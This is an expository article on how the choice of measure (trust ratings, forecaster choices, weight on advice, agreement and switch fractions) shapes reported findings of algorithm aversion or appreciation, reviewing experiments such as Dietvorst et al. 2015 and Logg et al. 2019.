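# How the Measuring Method Changes the Result in Studies of Human Trust in AI

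## Ratings, choices and advice taking: what each measure records

Research on human trust in artificial intelligence (AI) examines what people think of the outputs of computer systems and whether and how they use them. Psychologists began studying this long before today's AI, using simple statistical formulas that predicted such things as academic performance or parole violations, and much of the literature still uses the word "algorithm" for any rule or model that turns data into a forecast. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) cites a pooled analysis of 136 studies on human health and behaviour in which algorithms outperformed human forecasters by 10% on average. Researchers want to know whether people tend to accept or reject algorithmic advice, because people lose accuracy when they reject good advice, and when they accept bad advice they make errors that their own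 judgment might have avoided.

Published findings conflict. Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) concluded that people avoid algorithms after seeing them err, even when the algorithm has outperformed the human alternative. Some researchers use the term "algorithm aversion" only for this drop in use, but many others use it for any preference for human judgment over an algorithm that is at least as good. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, reported that people give more weight to the same advice when it is labelled as coming from an algorithm rather than a human. Their participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes, which could explain the different result. Darrah, Cheung and colleagues, in *Algorithm Appreciation Rather than Aversion in Judge-Advisor-Systems*, therefore tried to reproduce the aversion in two preregistered studies (with the plan fixed in advance).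 They gave participants feedback showing that the algorithm was good but imperfect, and still found appreciation.

One difference between these studies is the elicitation method, the procedure used to measure a person's trust or reliance. Dietvorst and colleagues asked people to choose a forecaster. Darrah and colleagues recorded how much weight people gave to a piece of advice. Readers need to know what each procedure records before attributing the conflicting results to that difference.

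### Trust and reliance

Researchers usually measure trust, a person's attitude toward an AI system, by asking the person about it. They measure reliance, which is acting on the system's output, by observing what the person does. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments on AI-assisted decisions, point out that someone may have a low opinion of a system and still have to rely on it. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, add that people also rely on systems to save time, reduce their workload, avoid risks or find out what the system can do. For example, an accountant may accept a program's figures to finish work sooner, not because they trust the program.

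Researchers do not always distinguish trust from reliance. Some call reliance "demonstrated trust", and a paper with "trust" in its title may report mostly behaviour. Reliance is appropriate if the person follows the AI when it is right and overrides it when it is wrong. Judging this requires a record of the correct answers.

### Ratings and choices

A rating measure is a question that participants answer on a scale. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) used one alongside two behavioural measures. In the first experiment, 1,994 people recruited through the online task marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk predicted the outcomes of forty speed dates. For each date, participants read about the two people, predicted whether one would want to see the other again, saw a model's yes-or-no prediction and could then revise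 their own. Halfway through, a screen showed participants their own accuracy so far and the model's. At the very end, they rated how much they had trusted the model's predictions before that screen and after it, from 1 ("I didn't trust it at all") to 10 ("I fully trust it"). Everyone earned $1.50, and some earned a further $0.10 for each correct final prediction, but nobody's pay depended on the rating.

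When no money is at stake, participants can answer honestly, but they can also answer carelessly or give the reply that sounds sensible. The timing also matters, because participants in this experiment rated how much they had trusted the model during the first half from memory, after learning how accurate it was.

A rating also lacks a natural zero. A 3 on a scale from 1 to 7 is below the midpoint, but a cautious person might give every adviser a 3. To find out which source someone favours, a researcher needs a second rating on the same scale. Dietvorst and colleagues asked participants how much confidence they had in the model's estimates and then in their own, using the same five-point scale. Studies also differ in what they ask people to rate. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, eight asked how confident people were in their decisions, five measured trust in automation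 and four asked for a rating of trust in the system. People who report high confidence in their own decisions could trust the AI or could believe they never needed it.

A choice measure records whether a person chooses to rely on an AI's judgment or a human's. In the first study by Dietvorst and colleagues, participants played the part of a business school admissions officer. They read that thoughtful analysts had built a statistical model from the records of hundreds of past students, and that the model used the same application data they would receive. They were then told that they would make ten forecasts of how real students had ranked among their classmates, and that a forecast within 5 percentiles of the truth earned $1. Before the first forecast, participants chose whether their own estimates or the model's would determine their bonus, and they could not change that choice in later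 rounds. They still made all ten forecasts and saw the model's forecast each time, but by then they could not act on it. In a later study in the same paper, the human alternative was another participant.

Unlike a rating, this decision affects earnings, since anyone who picks the worse forecaster can expect to earn less. But it records only a yes or no from each person, so a participant who finds the model marginally better counts the same as one who is certain it is better. Participants also judge the forecaster as a whole, before seeing any of the paid forecasts. They cannot combine the two sets of forecasts, although Logg and colleagues explain that a person who receives an estimate from one randomly selected individual should generally average it with their own if accuracy is the aim.

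### The advice-taking task

In an advice-taking task, also called a judge-advisor task, a person gives an estimate, sees advice and gives a final estimate. *The development of a task to study advice taking across nations* credits the design to Sniezek and Buckley (1995). The questions typically have numerical answers, such as the calories in a food, the date of a historical event or the distance between two cities, so that the researcher can measure advice taking on a continuous scale.

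Logg and colleagues adapted the task to algorithms. In one experiment, participants looked at a photograph and guessed the person's weight in pounds. They then read an estimate of 163 pounds, described as coming from either an algorithm or earlier participants, and guessed again. Accurate final guesses entered them into a raffle for $10. Only the stated source differed between the groups, so any gap between them had to come from what people assumed about that source.

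The usual result of such a task is the weight on advice, or WOA, the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the final estimate covers:

WOA = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a participant first guesses 180, reads the advice of 163 and settles on 172. The participant has moved 8 pounds out of a possible 17:

WOA = (172 − 180) / (163 − 180) = −8 / −17 = 0.47

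The minus signs cancel, so the measure works equally well for someone who starts too low. A WOA of 0 means that the final estimate ignores the advice, and a WOA of 1 means that it adopts the advice outright. (Raees and Papangelis print the fraction upside down in their appendix, which would turn 0.47 into 2.1. Their version also uses absolute distances, and these cannot distinguish a move toward the advice from a move away from it.)

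A weight of advice of 0.47, or 47%, is high compared with what people usually give. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, which pools 346 results from 129 datasets, puts the average at 32% for advisers whose description suggests low quality, 37% for neutral descriptions and 48% for high quality. The participant still gave slightly more weight to their own estimate, which made up 53% of the final answer of 172.

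That blend shows how one person, without changing their mind, can produce three results that look incompatible. The participant might rate the AI 3 on a scale from 1 to 7 because they have no idea how it works. If they had to stake a bonus on a single estimate, they might pick their own, which carries slightly more weight in their mind. A researcher with only the rating would probably write that the participant distrusts AI, and one with only the choice would count a case of algorithm aversion. In an advice-taking study, the researcher would compare the 0.47 with the result from a group told that the 163 came from another person. If that group moved by about 0.37, as the pooled figure for neutral descriptions suggests it might, the participant would add to the evidence for algorithm appreciation.

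Logg and colleagues warn that WOA and choice measure somewhat different psychological phenomena. They note that people are attached to their intuitive judgments and may follow them even when they admit that another answer is more likely to be correct.

### Weak points of the weight on advice

Most of the WOA's technical problems come from its denominator, the distance between the participant's first guess and the algorithm's advice. If the first guess happens to be 163, the same as the advice, the denominator is zero and the WOA is undefined. The researcher then has to drop the case, even though the participant may well have taken the advice seriously.

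A first guess close to the advice causes a different problem, because small revisions then have a large effect on the WOA. Suppose the advice is 163 pounds and someone moves from 165 to 160, perhaps because a second look at the photograph suggested a lighter person. The WOA is −5 / −2, or 2.5. Had they ended at 166, it would have been −0.5. Each pound of revision changes the WOA by 0.5 when the gap between first guess and advice is 2 pounds, but by only 0.02 when the gap is 50 pounds.

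Researchers usually deal with this by cutting the values off at 0 and 1, as Logg and colleagues did, so the 2.5 becomes a 1 and the −0.5 becomes a 0. This is sensible, but a participant who deliberately moves away from an algorithm's advice is then recorded as merely ignoring it, even though moving away is about as clear a sign of aversion as the task could produce.

*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) handles the problem in two ways. For its summary of WOA it keeps only the rounds in which advice and first estimate differ by at least 5 units, cuts the ratios to the range from 0 to 1, averages within each participant and then averages across participants. It also reports what happens under other thresholds and cut-offs. Its main estimate uses a different method, fitting one weight w to all rounds together so as to minimise the sum of

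[(final − first) − w × (advice − first)]²

Without the limits on w, the solution is an average of the individual WOA values, each weighted by the square of its round's gap. Rounds with tiny gaps therefore hardly affect the result.

The choice among these treatments can change the reported weight considerably. For example, if one round has a gap of 2 and a WOA of 2.5, and another has a gap of 20 and a WOA of 0.4, the plain average is 1.45. Capping WOA at 1 before averaging gives 0.70, dropping the round with the small gap gives 0.40, and the fitted weight is 0.42. The differences should shrink with many participants, but two studies can still report different weights for similar behaviour if only one of them drops small gaps. The squared weighting also lets distant advice dominate the result, and people may treat distant advice differently. Himmelstein (2022), a paper on a statistical model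 of advice taking, describes a study in which people estimated distances between European capitals and discounted both advice that was too similar to their own estimate and advice that was too different.

Averaging WOA values can mislead even when the values themselves are clean. Himmelstein shows data from several studies in which the values cluster at 0, at 1 and somewhere between. His model therefore has two stages. A person first decides, with little effort, whether to decline the advice, adopt it or compromise, and only those who compromise do the harder work of choosing a number. Suppose that four of ten participants ignore the advice, three move halfway towards it and three adopt it. Their mean WOA is 0.45, the same as for ten people who each move 45% of the way, even though seven people in the first group were far from that mean. If the advice is badly wrong, three people in the first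 group copy the whole error, while everyone in the second group takes on a little less than half of it.

Advice can affect a person even when their WOA is 0. Schultze and colleagues (2015) found that people are much more likely to keep their first estimate when the advice is close to it, but that they use such advice as confirmation and become more confident in their final answer. *The Bad Thing About Good Advice* explains more generally that a best guess is only part of a belief, and that advice can narrow the range of answers a person considers likely without changing their guess. A study that records only the first and final estimates will count this person among those who ignored the AI.

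### Yes-or-no decisions

Many AI systems give a verdict instead of a number, such as whether to grant a loan or whether there is a tumour. People can't move partway from yes to no, so researchers count decisions. Yin and colleagues defined the two usual measures for their speed-dating task. The agreement fraction is the share of final decisions that match the AI's advice. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the AI's answer.

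Two participants can have the same agreement fraction even if one is twice as likely to switch to the model's answer after initially disagreeing. Suppose each makes 20 decisions. The first initially agrees with the model on 14 and switches to its answer on 2 of the other 6. The second initially agrees on 8 and switches on 8 of the other 12. If neither abandons an answer that already matched, both finish with 16 matches and an agreement fraction of 0.80, but their switch fractions are 0.33 and 0.67. Ibrahim and colleagues observe that counting accepted answers cannot separate reliance from cases in which the person already held the same view.

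The same ambiguity exists with numbers. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) describes a participant whose final prediction is close to the model's. The participant may have started far away and made a large update, or started close and barely moved, and only the WOA distinguishes the two. The switch fraction roughly corresponds to the WOA because both measure how much participants move toward the AI's answer, while the agreement fraction and the closeness of the final answer measure only where they end up. The switch fraction also shares a weakness of the WOA. It is undefined for a participant who never disagrees with the AI, and it can only be 0, 0.5 or 1 for one who disagrees twice.

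The WOA and the switch fraction both require participants to give a first answer before they see the AI's advice. Twenty of the 22 experiments in the review by Raees and Papangelis used this two-step procedure. Four showed the advice together with the task, some of them as one part of a larger study. In that design, researchers can count agreement but not switching. People outside the laboratory often see AI advice this way, with the suggestion already on the screen.

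### When a result flips

The measures have different units, so the simplest way to compare them is by which source people favour. For ratings, this is the AI's average rating minus the human's. For choices, it is the share of people who pick the AI minus the share who pick the human. For advice taking, it is the average WOA under the AI label minus the average under the human label. Each difference is positive when people favour the AI and negative when they favour the human. A flip occurs when changing the elicitation method reverses the sign. Both differences should also be large enough to rule out chance, because a clear preference on one measure and a null result on another are not a reversal.

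Measures can also differ in the size of an effect while agreeing on its direction, as they did in the experiment by Yin and colleagues. The researchers told each group of participants that the model had been 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% accurate on earlier data, except for one group that received no figure. Before participants had seen any results, this information accounted for 3.6% of the variation in agreement fractions, 6.1% in switch fractions and 4.9% in trust ratings. After the feedback screen, these figures fell to 0.7%, 1.4% and 0.8%. When the researchers then compared the groups pair by pair, they found five reliable differences in switching and none in agreement. A study that recorded only agreement could therefore have missed the differences in switching. On all three measures, however, higher stated accuracy went with more trust or reliance.

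Ratings and reliance can favour the same adviser across a group even when they are uncorrelated from person to person. Suppose every participant in a study rates the AI above a human adviser and also moves further toward the AI's advice than the human's, but the people who rate the AI highest move no further toward its advice than the rest. Ratings would then not predict who relies on the AI more, though the group would favour the AI on both measures. Ratings and reliance can also be perfectly correlated from person to person while the group as a whole rates the AI below the human but gives the AI's advice more weight.

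The imaginary participant who guessed 172 pounds chose between the AI's estimate and their own, whereas the WOA comparison was between the AI's advice and another person's, so both the procedure and the alternative to the AI changed. Readers comparing two such studies would see a real reversal. To attribute it to the elicitation method alone, a researcher has to keep the task, the AI and the human alternative the same and vary only the way of asking.

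## Choosing a forecaster and taking its advice: the 2015 and 2019 experiments

The 2015 experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues and the 2019 experiments by Logg and colleagues differed in how they measured trust, in whether participants had seen the algorithm make mistakes, and in whether participants compared it with themselves or with someone else. The measuring method alone therefore may not explain the conflicting results. A popular summary of this research attributes the conflict to that method, saying that people avoid algorithms when they choose a forecaster (from the 2015 paper) and appreciate them when they take advice (from the 2019 paper). However, Logg and colleagues also ran choice experiments, and most of their participants chose the algorithm.

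### Betting on a model before and after seeing it err

Dietvorst and colleagues ran five studies with 2,367 participants in total. Studies 1, 2 and 4 took place in a university laboratory and used the admissions task, in which participants forecast how business students had ranked among their classmates. In Studies 3a and 3b, which ran online, participants predicted where a US state ranked, from 1 to 50, by its number of departing airline passengers in 2011, using facts such as its population rank and its number of major airports. Before making a single paid forecast, they chose whether their own forecast or a statistical model's would set their bonus. A perfect forecast earned $1, and each rank of error took off 15 cents.

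The researchers varied what participants saw before that choice, randomly splitting them into four groups in every study except Study 2. A control group went straight to the choice. The other three groups first did unpaid practice rounds, 15 in the admissions task and 10 in the airline task, and saw the correct answer after each one. One group made its own forecasts, one watched the model's forecasts, and one did both.

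The model was more accurate than people in every study. People's forecasts had 15–29% more error than the model's in the admissions task and 90–97% more in the airline task. In Study 3b, participants would have earned an average of 49 cents by using the model's forecast and 30 cents by using their own.

*Reproducing the original findings*, a teaching text that reruns the analysis of Study 3b on the original data, gives the number of people in each group who bet on the model:

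| What participants saw before choosing | Chose the model | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 145 of 267 | 54% |
| Their own forecasts | 157 of 261 | 60% |
| The model's forecasts | 111 of 253 | 44% |
| Both | 106 of 255 | 42% |

Most people chose the model if they had not seen it perform and themselves if they had, although the control group's 54% for the model is close enough to half to be chance. The measure, the model and the human alternative were the same in all four groups, so a choice measure can show a preference for either the model or the human. Participants' own errors had little effect, as 51% of those who had practised forecasting chose the model, compared with 49% of those who had not.

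The test statistics in the paper imply that seeing both sets of forecasts lowered the share choosing the model by roughly 40 percentage points in Study 1, 13 in Study 3a, 16 in Study 3b and 23 in Study 4. *Replication report resources*, from the same teaching text, notes that Jung and Seiter (2021) repeated Study 3b and found an effect similar to the original.

Across the five studies, 83% of the people who saw both the model's and the human's forecasts saw the model do better. Even these people were less likely to choose the model than people who had never seen it perform, though the difference was not statistically significant in Study 3a.

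High expectations may be part of the reason. The control group in Study 3b expected the model to get 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got 6. People who had watched it perform gave a lower estimate of 15 or 16, but still thought it more likely than themselves to be exactly right. Among all participants in the study who expected the model to be exactly right more often than they would be, 63% of those who had not seen it perform chose it, compared with 55% of those who had. Participants also thought that humans were better at learning from mistakes and improving with practice, which would make human errors seem more temporary.

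Study 2 gave everyone both kinds of practice and varied only the payment rule. Some participants earned $1 for each forecast within 20 percentiles of the truth, and others worked under stricter rules. Participants under the lenient rule were less likely to choose the model, although one of the two comparisons fell just short of statistical significance. They were more confident in themselves than the others were (3.20 against 2.67 on a five-point scale) and no less confident in the model. Two studies that both offer a paid choice can therefore get different results if one pays for less accurate forecasts.

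In Study 3b, ratings and choices even favoured different forecasters. People who had seen both sets of forecasts gave the model an average confidence rating of 3.36 out of 5 and themselves 2.90, yet 58% of them bet on themselves. Those who had seen only the model perform rated it 3.34 and themselves 2.83, and 56% bet on themselves. Both measures came from the same people and concerned the same task, model and human alternative. They rated the forecasters just after choosing, when they might have been tempted to justify their choice, but on average they still rated the model higher.

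Dietvorst and colleagues offer a partial explanation. Across their studies, most people who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human, especially if they had seen the model perform. A minority who strongly favour the model can therefore make the average rating favour it even when most people choose the human. They also suggest that the confidence question may not capture all of people's dislike for a model they have seen err. The reversal was clearest in the airline task, whereas in Study 1, people who had seen the model perform rated it about the same as themselves.

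### How a finding about errors became a finding about distrust

Berkeley Dietvorst told Knowledge at Wharton that the researchers had expected people to dislike algorithms at first and to use them more after seeing how well they forecast. They found "completely the opposite." People were willing to use an algorithm until they saw it make a mistake.

Later authors often left out that condition. Logg and colleagues complain that other research cites the 2015 paper as evidence of a general aversion, and they give two examples. Prahl and Van Swol's *Understanding algorithm aversion* (2017) cited it for the claim that "humans are trusted more than computers", which does not fit the groups who had not seen the model perform. The second example is weaker. Petropoulos, Fildes and Goodwin (2016) wrote that people reject models "even when given evidence of the superior performance of models", which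 is close to what happened in the groups that saw both sets of forecasts. But "even when" implies that people rejected the model despite the evidence, whereas in the experiments it was the evidence that put them off. Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?* has the same problem, since it describes algorithm aversion as a tendency to distrust algorithms "even after seeing them outperform humans".

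Journalists also tended to start with the general version of the finding. In *Here's Why People Trust Human Judgment Over Algorithms*, Frick (2015) introduced algorithm aversion to business readers as a preference for one's gut over an algorithm that consistently does better. Frick then explained, correctly, that seeing the algorithm's results made people less likely to bet on it.

The original authors' wording made this easy. The abstract of the 2015 paper first says that forecasters "often choose the human forecaster" and calls this algorithm aversion. It then adds that people are especially averse to algorithms they have seen perform. *The Tragedy of Algorithm Aversion*, which collects definitions of the term from the literature, treats the first, general statement as the 2015 definition. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey did not settle the meaning in their next paper, *Overcoming Algorithm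 Aversion*. Its abstract uses the term for the failure to use algorithms "after learning that they are imperfect", but another version of the text says only that the aversion is "especially pronounced" after people have seen an error.

The broader usage has some support. In the control group of Study 3b, 46% of participants turned down a model that had about half their own error, without having seen it make a mistake. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that seeing errors cannot explain those refusals. But these participants had only a short description to judge by, and a nearly even split between two forecasters of unknown quality is weak evidence of distrust.

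The psychologist Tania Lombrozo raised another doubt soon after publication, in WPSU's *Embrace Your Inner Algorithm* (2015). She pointed out that someone may prefer Thai food to Indian food without being averse to Indian food. Similarly, a choice between two forecasters cannot show whether someone is averse to one or just mildly prefers the other.

### The same advice under two labels

Participants in Logg and colleagues' experiments had not seen the algorithm perform. The advice they received was an average of earlier participants' guesses. Because the guesses came from people and averaging is a simple algorithm, the researchers could honestly label the same advice as coming from either people or an algorithm.

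In Experiment 1A, participants guessed a person's weight from a photograph. The advice they received was 163 pounds, one pound below the true weight. In Experiment 1B, they predicted where ten songs would rank that week on the Billboard Hot 100, an American music chart. In Experiment 1C, they read a description of a man or a woman, saw a photograph of a possible date and predicted, on scales from 1 to 100, how attractive and funny the first person would find the second and how much they would enjoy dinner together. The researchers chose songs and dating to see whether people would still favour the algorithm in matters of taste. In Experiment 2, participants again guessed a weight from the photograph, but the human adviser was a single earlier participant instead of a group.

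| Experiment | Task | WOA, algorithm label | WOA, human label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A (202 people) | Weight from a photograph | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| 1B (215 people) | Song rankings | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| 1C (286 people) | Romantic attraction | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| 2, separate groups (102 people) | Weight from a photograph | 0.50 | 0.35 |

The gap was between 0.12 and 0.16 each time. In Experiment 1A, the algorithm label also raised people's confidence more. Participants estimated the chance that their guess was within 10 pounds of the truth. This estimate rose from 71% to 80% after advice labeled as coming from an algorithm, but only to 75% after the same advice labeled as coming from people.

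The description of the algorithm seems to have mattered little. Participants in Experiment 1A read that it had run calculations on other people's estimates, which might have made its advice seem like a crowd's judgment. Those in 1B and 1C read only that an algorithm had made the estimate, and the gap was about the same. The description of the human source may not have mattered much either. Participants gave a weight of 0.30 to a group average in Experiment 1A and 0.35 to one stranger's estimate in Experiment 2, although an average is usually more accurate. This comparison is rough because the two experiments drew on different populations.

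In Experiment 1D, the team asked 119 academic researchers, recruited mainly through the mailing list of a society for the study of judgment and decision making, to predict the result of Experiment 1C. The researchers saw the original materials, read an explanation of WOA and had a better chance of winning $100 if they predicted accurately. On average they expected participants to give human advice 0.14 more weight than the algorithm's, but participants had given it less. Senior researchers did no better than graduate students. Logg and colleagues take the researchers' error as a sign of how widespread the belief in algorithm aversion had become. The task may also have contributed to the error, because someone who has never heard of the 2015 paper could reasonably doubt that people want a computer's view on who will enjoy a dinner date. The team did not ask for predictions about the photograph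 or the songs.

The preference for the algorithm did not extend to experts. Experiment 4 compared 301 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk with 70 US national security professionals. Besides guessing the weight in the photograph, both groups estimated the probability of three events: that Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016, that a North American or European government would impose sanctions over a cyber attack by the end of that year, and that the United Kingdom would formally start to leave the European Union before July 2017. The laypeople again gave more weight to advice labeled as coming from an algorithm. The experts gave little weight to advice from either source.

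This made the experts' forecasts somewhat less accurate. Experts and laypeople forecast about equally well when the advice was labelled as human, but laypeople did better when it was labelled as coming from an algorithm. The evidence comes from only three events, and the advice was not equally good for all of them. It put the chance of sanctions at 12%, but they happened two days before the deadline, so experts who ignored that advice had a chance to do better than people who followed it. The experts also differed from the laypeople in more than expertise; for example, all but three of the 70 experts were men.

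### When Logg's participants had to choose

In another group in Experiment 2, 52 people guessed the weight from the photograph and then chose whether to see advice from an algorithm or from another participant. Three-quarters of them (39) chose the algorithm. Logg and colleagues had suspected that people might favour an algorithm only when they had no human adviser to compare it with, but most still favoured it when they could compare the two. The stakes were low, though, because participants decided only whose estimate to read and could then ignore it.

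Experiment 3 was a stricter test. The researchers used the airline task from Dietvorst and colleagues, in which participants' choice of forecaster affected their pay. They ran only the control condition, so nobody saw any forecasts before choosing. They randomly assigned 403 participants to choose between the algorithm and themselves or between the algorithm and another participant. Of those choosing between the algorithm and another participant, 88% chose the algorithm, compared with 66% of those choosing between the algorithm and themselves.

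The confidence ratings help to explain the difference of 22 percentage points. Confidence in the algorithm was about the same in both groups (3.80 out of 5 when participants compared it with another participant and 3.72 when they compared it with themselves). But participants rated themselves higher (2.86) than they rated another participant (2.53), so fewer chose the algorithm over themselves than over another participant.

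The 66% is also higher than the 54% in the control group of Study 3b, which faced the same choice with nearly the same materials. The gap is too large to be due to chance alone, and the confidence ratings do not explain it because they were nearly the same in both studies. Average confidence was 3.75 for the model and 2.92 for oneself in the earlier study, and 3.72 and 2.86 in the later one. The participants came from different samples, recruited several years apart, and may have differed in how readily they acted on similar opinions. Most participants in both groups chose the algorithm.

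### Errors and the human alternative

These choices contradict the first half of the popular summary. People who had not seen the algorithm make mistakes either chose it more often than the human or split about evenly, whether the alternative was their own forecasts or another participant's. In the 2015 experiments, a majority chose the human over the model only after seeing the model perform.

Researchers have had more trouble showing that errors also reduce the weight people give to advice. In *Watch Me Improve* (2021), an advice-taking study, reliance on human and algorithmic advisers did not differ when the advisers were unfamiliar, but did when they were familiar and had made errors. Demonstrating an adviser's ability to learn offset this effect, which fits the 2015 participants' belief that humans improve and models do not. Leffrang, Bösch and Müller's *Do People Recover from Algorithm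 Aversion?* followed people through a series of forecasts that included bad advice from an otherwise good adviser. This study did not confirm the aversion, but it had only 87 participants.

The elicitation method may still matter once people have seen a model make errors. In paid choices, people moved away from the model in all four of the 2015 studies that tested this and in the replication, but the results from advice taking are mixed. Testing whether the method matters would take an experiment that shows everyone the same errors and varies only the elicitation method.

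The effect of the human alternative is easier to isolate, because Experiment 3 varied it directly. It also made a difference in 2015. In Study 4, each participant saw exactly what someone in Study 1 had seen, then chose between the model's forecasts and that person's. Again, seeing the model perform made people less likely to choose it, so the effect does not depend on pride in one's own forecasts. But participants were more willing overall to bet on the model against a stranger than those in Study 1 had been to bet on it against themselves. Dietvorst and colleagues advise caution about comparing separate experiments, but Experiment 3 later found the same difference with random assignment.

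Advice taking also depends on how much people trust their own judgment, although the usual comparison between advice from algorithms and advice from people hides this. In Experiment 1A, participants gave the algorithm's estimate less weight than their own first guess, and other people's advice even less. The national security experts are a clearer case because, in the advice-taking task, they discounted advice from both algorithms and people. If they had instead chosen between their own forecasts and an algorithm's, many would probably have picked their own, and a researcher might have called them averse to algorithms without learning that they also discounted people's advice.

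In *Not So Averse After All*, Kotzian, Weißenberger and Prinz make a related objection to the traditional choice measure, that it requires people to abandon their own forecast altogether. A manager who would adjust a sales forecast after seeing a model's figure may still refuse to give up the right to forecast. The researchers replaced the measure with a different instrument.

Logg and colleagues conclude from people's attachment to their own intuitions that someone may endorse an adviser and still not act on the advice. They see this as a reason to prefer the WOA. Cade Massey, who co-wrote the 2015 paper, described doing something similar in the interview with Knowledge at Wharton. He publishes American football rankings with a former student, and their model once favoured Texas against Oklahoma more than the betting market did. The pair had never overridden the model before, but Massey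 followed Texas closely and thought the team was terrible that year. He refused to publish the pick, and Texas won.

However, some choices did more than record endorsement. In the 2015 studies and in Experiment 3, the choice determined people's pay, so choosing the algorithm meant acting on its forecast. The gap between endorsing and acting appears more clearly in Study 3b, where people rated the model above themselves and then chose to have their own forecasts determine their pay. It also appears in Experiment 2, where the choice was not binding. Participants who chose the algorithm's advice over another person's gave it an average weight of 0.52, keeping almost half the weight on their own first guess.

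## Forecasting studies in which the method itself was compared

Two forecasting studies examined the effect of the measure more directly. In *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic forecasts*, Harvey and De Baets (2025) examined contradictory findings on outcome feedback, or telling people how the things they forecast turned out. In one group of studies, people preferred an algorithm's forecasts when they got no feedback and human forecasts when they did. In another group, the reverse was true. In *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice*, Himmelstein and Budescu (2023) asked people which source of advice they preferred and measured how much advice from each source changed their forecasts.

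### Cues and time series

The studies in which feedback turned people against algorithms used cue-based tasks, in which the forecaster predicts an outcome for each case from a few facts, or cues, about it. In the airline task, for example, the cues were facts about each state, such as its population rank. Each state is a separate problem, so seeing the answer for one helps with the next only because it shows the forecaster how much each cue matters.

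In a time-series task, the forecaster sees past values of a single quantity and predicts a later one. A shop manager with three years of monthly ice cream sales, for example, has to spot the summer peak and any long-term growth while ignoring random ups and downs.

The cue-based studies of feedback had measured preference and the time-series studies had measured advice taking, although either measure can be used with either task. Comparing the two groups of studies therefore meant comparing different tasks and different measures at once.

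### Feedback in advice-taking studies

In one of the best-known advice-taking studies in forecasting, Önkal and colleagues (2009) compared advice from human experts with advice from statistical methods. Prahl and Van Swol's *Understanding algorithm aversion* cites the study as evidence that people discount automated advice, especially compared with human advice. According to *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, participants gave the statistical advice a weight of only 0.28, even though they had read that it was of good quality. In 2015, Dietvorst and colleagues cited the study alongside research in which people judged professionals more harshly for consulting an algorithm. They called all of this work evidence of algorithm aversion, although some of it measured advice taking and some measured opinions.

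In the flood experiment by Leffrang and colleagues, participants did get feedback. They played the manager of a flood protection organisation. In each of ten rounds, they looked at a chart of a river's recent water levels and forecast the next turning point. They then saw a forecast from an "algorithm" or an "expert" and gave a final figure, which set the height of their sandbags. After each round they learned the true water level. They started with 30,000 tokens, lost 50 for every centimetre of error and received a bonus for the tokens they had left. The researchers made the first piece of advice so bad that participants who followed it lost 30% of their tokens, and made the other nine good.

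The average WOA was 0.40 for the algorithm and 0.31 for the expert. After the bad advice, the weight on the two advisers changed by almost the same amount. Between the second round and the tenth, however, the weight on the algorithm's advice rose by 0.28 more than the weight on the expert's. This difference was significant only at the 10% level, but it grew to 0.32 and was significant at the 5% level once the researchers controlled for participants' initial expectations. The result fits the pattern Harvey and De Baets describe for time series but cannot establish it, because all participants received feedback.

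Other advice-taking studies fit the pattern less well. *Understanding algorithm aversion* did not find that people generally use human advice more than automated advice, but after bad advice, participants cut their use of automated advice significantly more than their use of human advice. In *A longitudinal approach for understanding algorithm use*, 401 people made financial predictions outside the laboratory over 18 days. They similarly tended to use inaccurate advice less when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human.

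*Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) cites both Prahl and Van Swol and the 2015 paper for the finding that people rely less on algorithmic advice after seeing it err. The two papers did find effects in the same direction, even though one measured how much advice people used and the other measured which forecaster they bet on. Advice-taking studies therefore tend to contradict preference studies on the effect of feedback, but some agree with them.

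Some of the exceptions may depend on whether the feedback showed the adviser succeeding or failing. *Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors* (2021) covered both cases in an investment experiment that ran over several game days. At first, people adopted advice from a human adviser and from an algorithm about equally often (56% and 57.7%). Adoption of the algorithm's advice then grew, and by day 7 it was 16.3 percentage points ahead. After a failure that day, adoption of both advisers' advice fell to roughly its starting level. The same measure would therefore have shown a preference for the algorithm if the study had stopped on day 7, and no preference if it had covered only the days after the failure.

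### One measure for both tasks

In their first experiment, Harvey and De Baets used a time-series task but measured preference, as the cue-based studies had done. People forecasting a time series now responded to feedback in the same way as people in the cue-based studies, so the disagreement about feedback disappeared.

| Studies | Task | Measure | Effect of feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier research | Cue-based | Preference | Away from the algorithm |
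| Earlier research | Time series | Advice taking | Toward the algorithm |
| Harvey and De Baets, first experiment | Time series | Preference | Away from the algorithm |

If the type of task had caused the disagreement, the disagreement should have remained when the measure changed. It didn't, which suggests that the measure was the cause. The effect of feedback differs between the two groups of studies in direction, not just size, so a company deciding whether to show its planners how past forecasts turned out would get opposite recommendations from them.

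In *Introduction to the Special Issue on Judgment in Forecasting*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues write that Harvey and De Baets reconcile the conflicting findings. (Harvey was one of the issue's five editors.) The description is fair for the results on preference. The comparison with advice taking is less secure, because it is between the new experiment and earlier studies that may also have differed in participants, advisers and the errors people saw.

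The table also lacks a fourth combination, a cue-based task with advice taking. If the measure explained everything, people in such a study would favour human advice when they get no feedback, as they reportedly do with time series. Logg and colleagues came close to this test by asking people to predict song rankings and romantic attraction. Their participants had not seen the adviser perform, yet they gave more weight to the algorithm's advice, so the measure can't be the whole explanation. The type of human adviser may also matter, since Logg and colleagues compared the algorithm with ordinary participants, while Önkal and colleagues compared a statistical method with experts.

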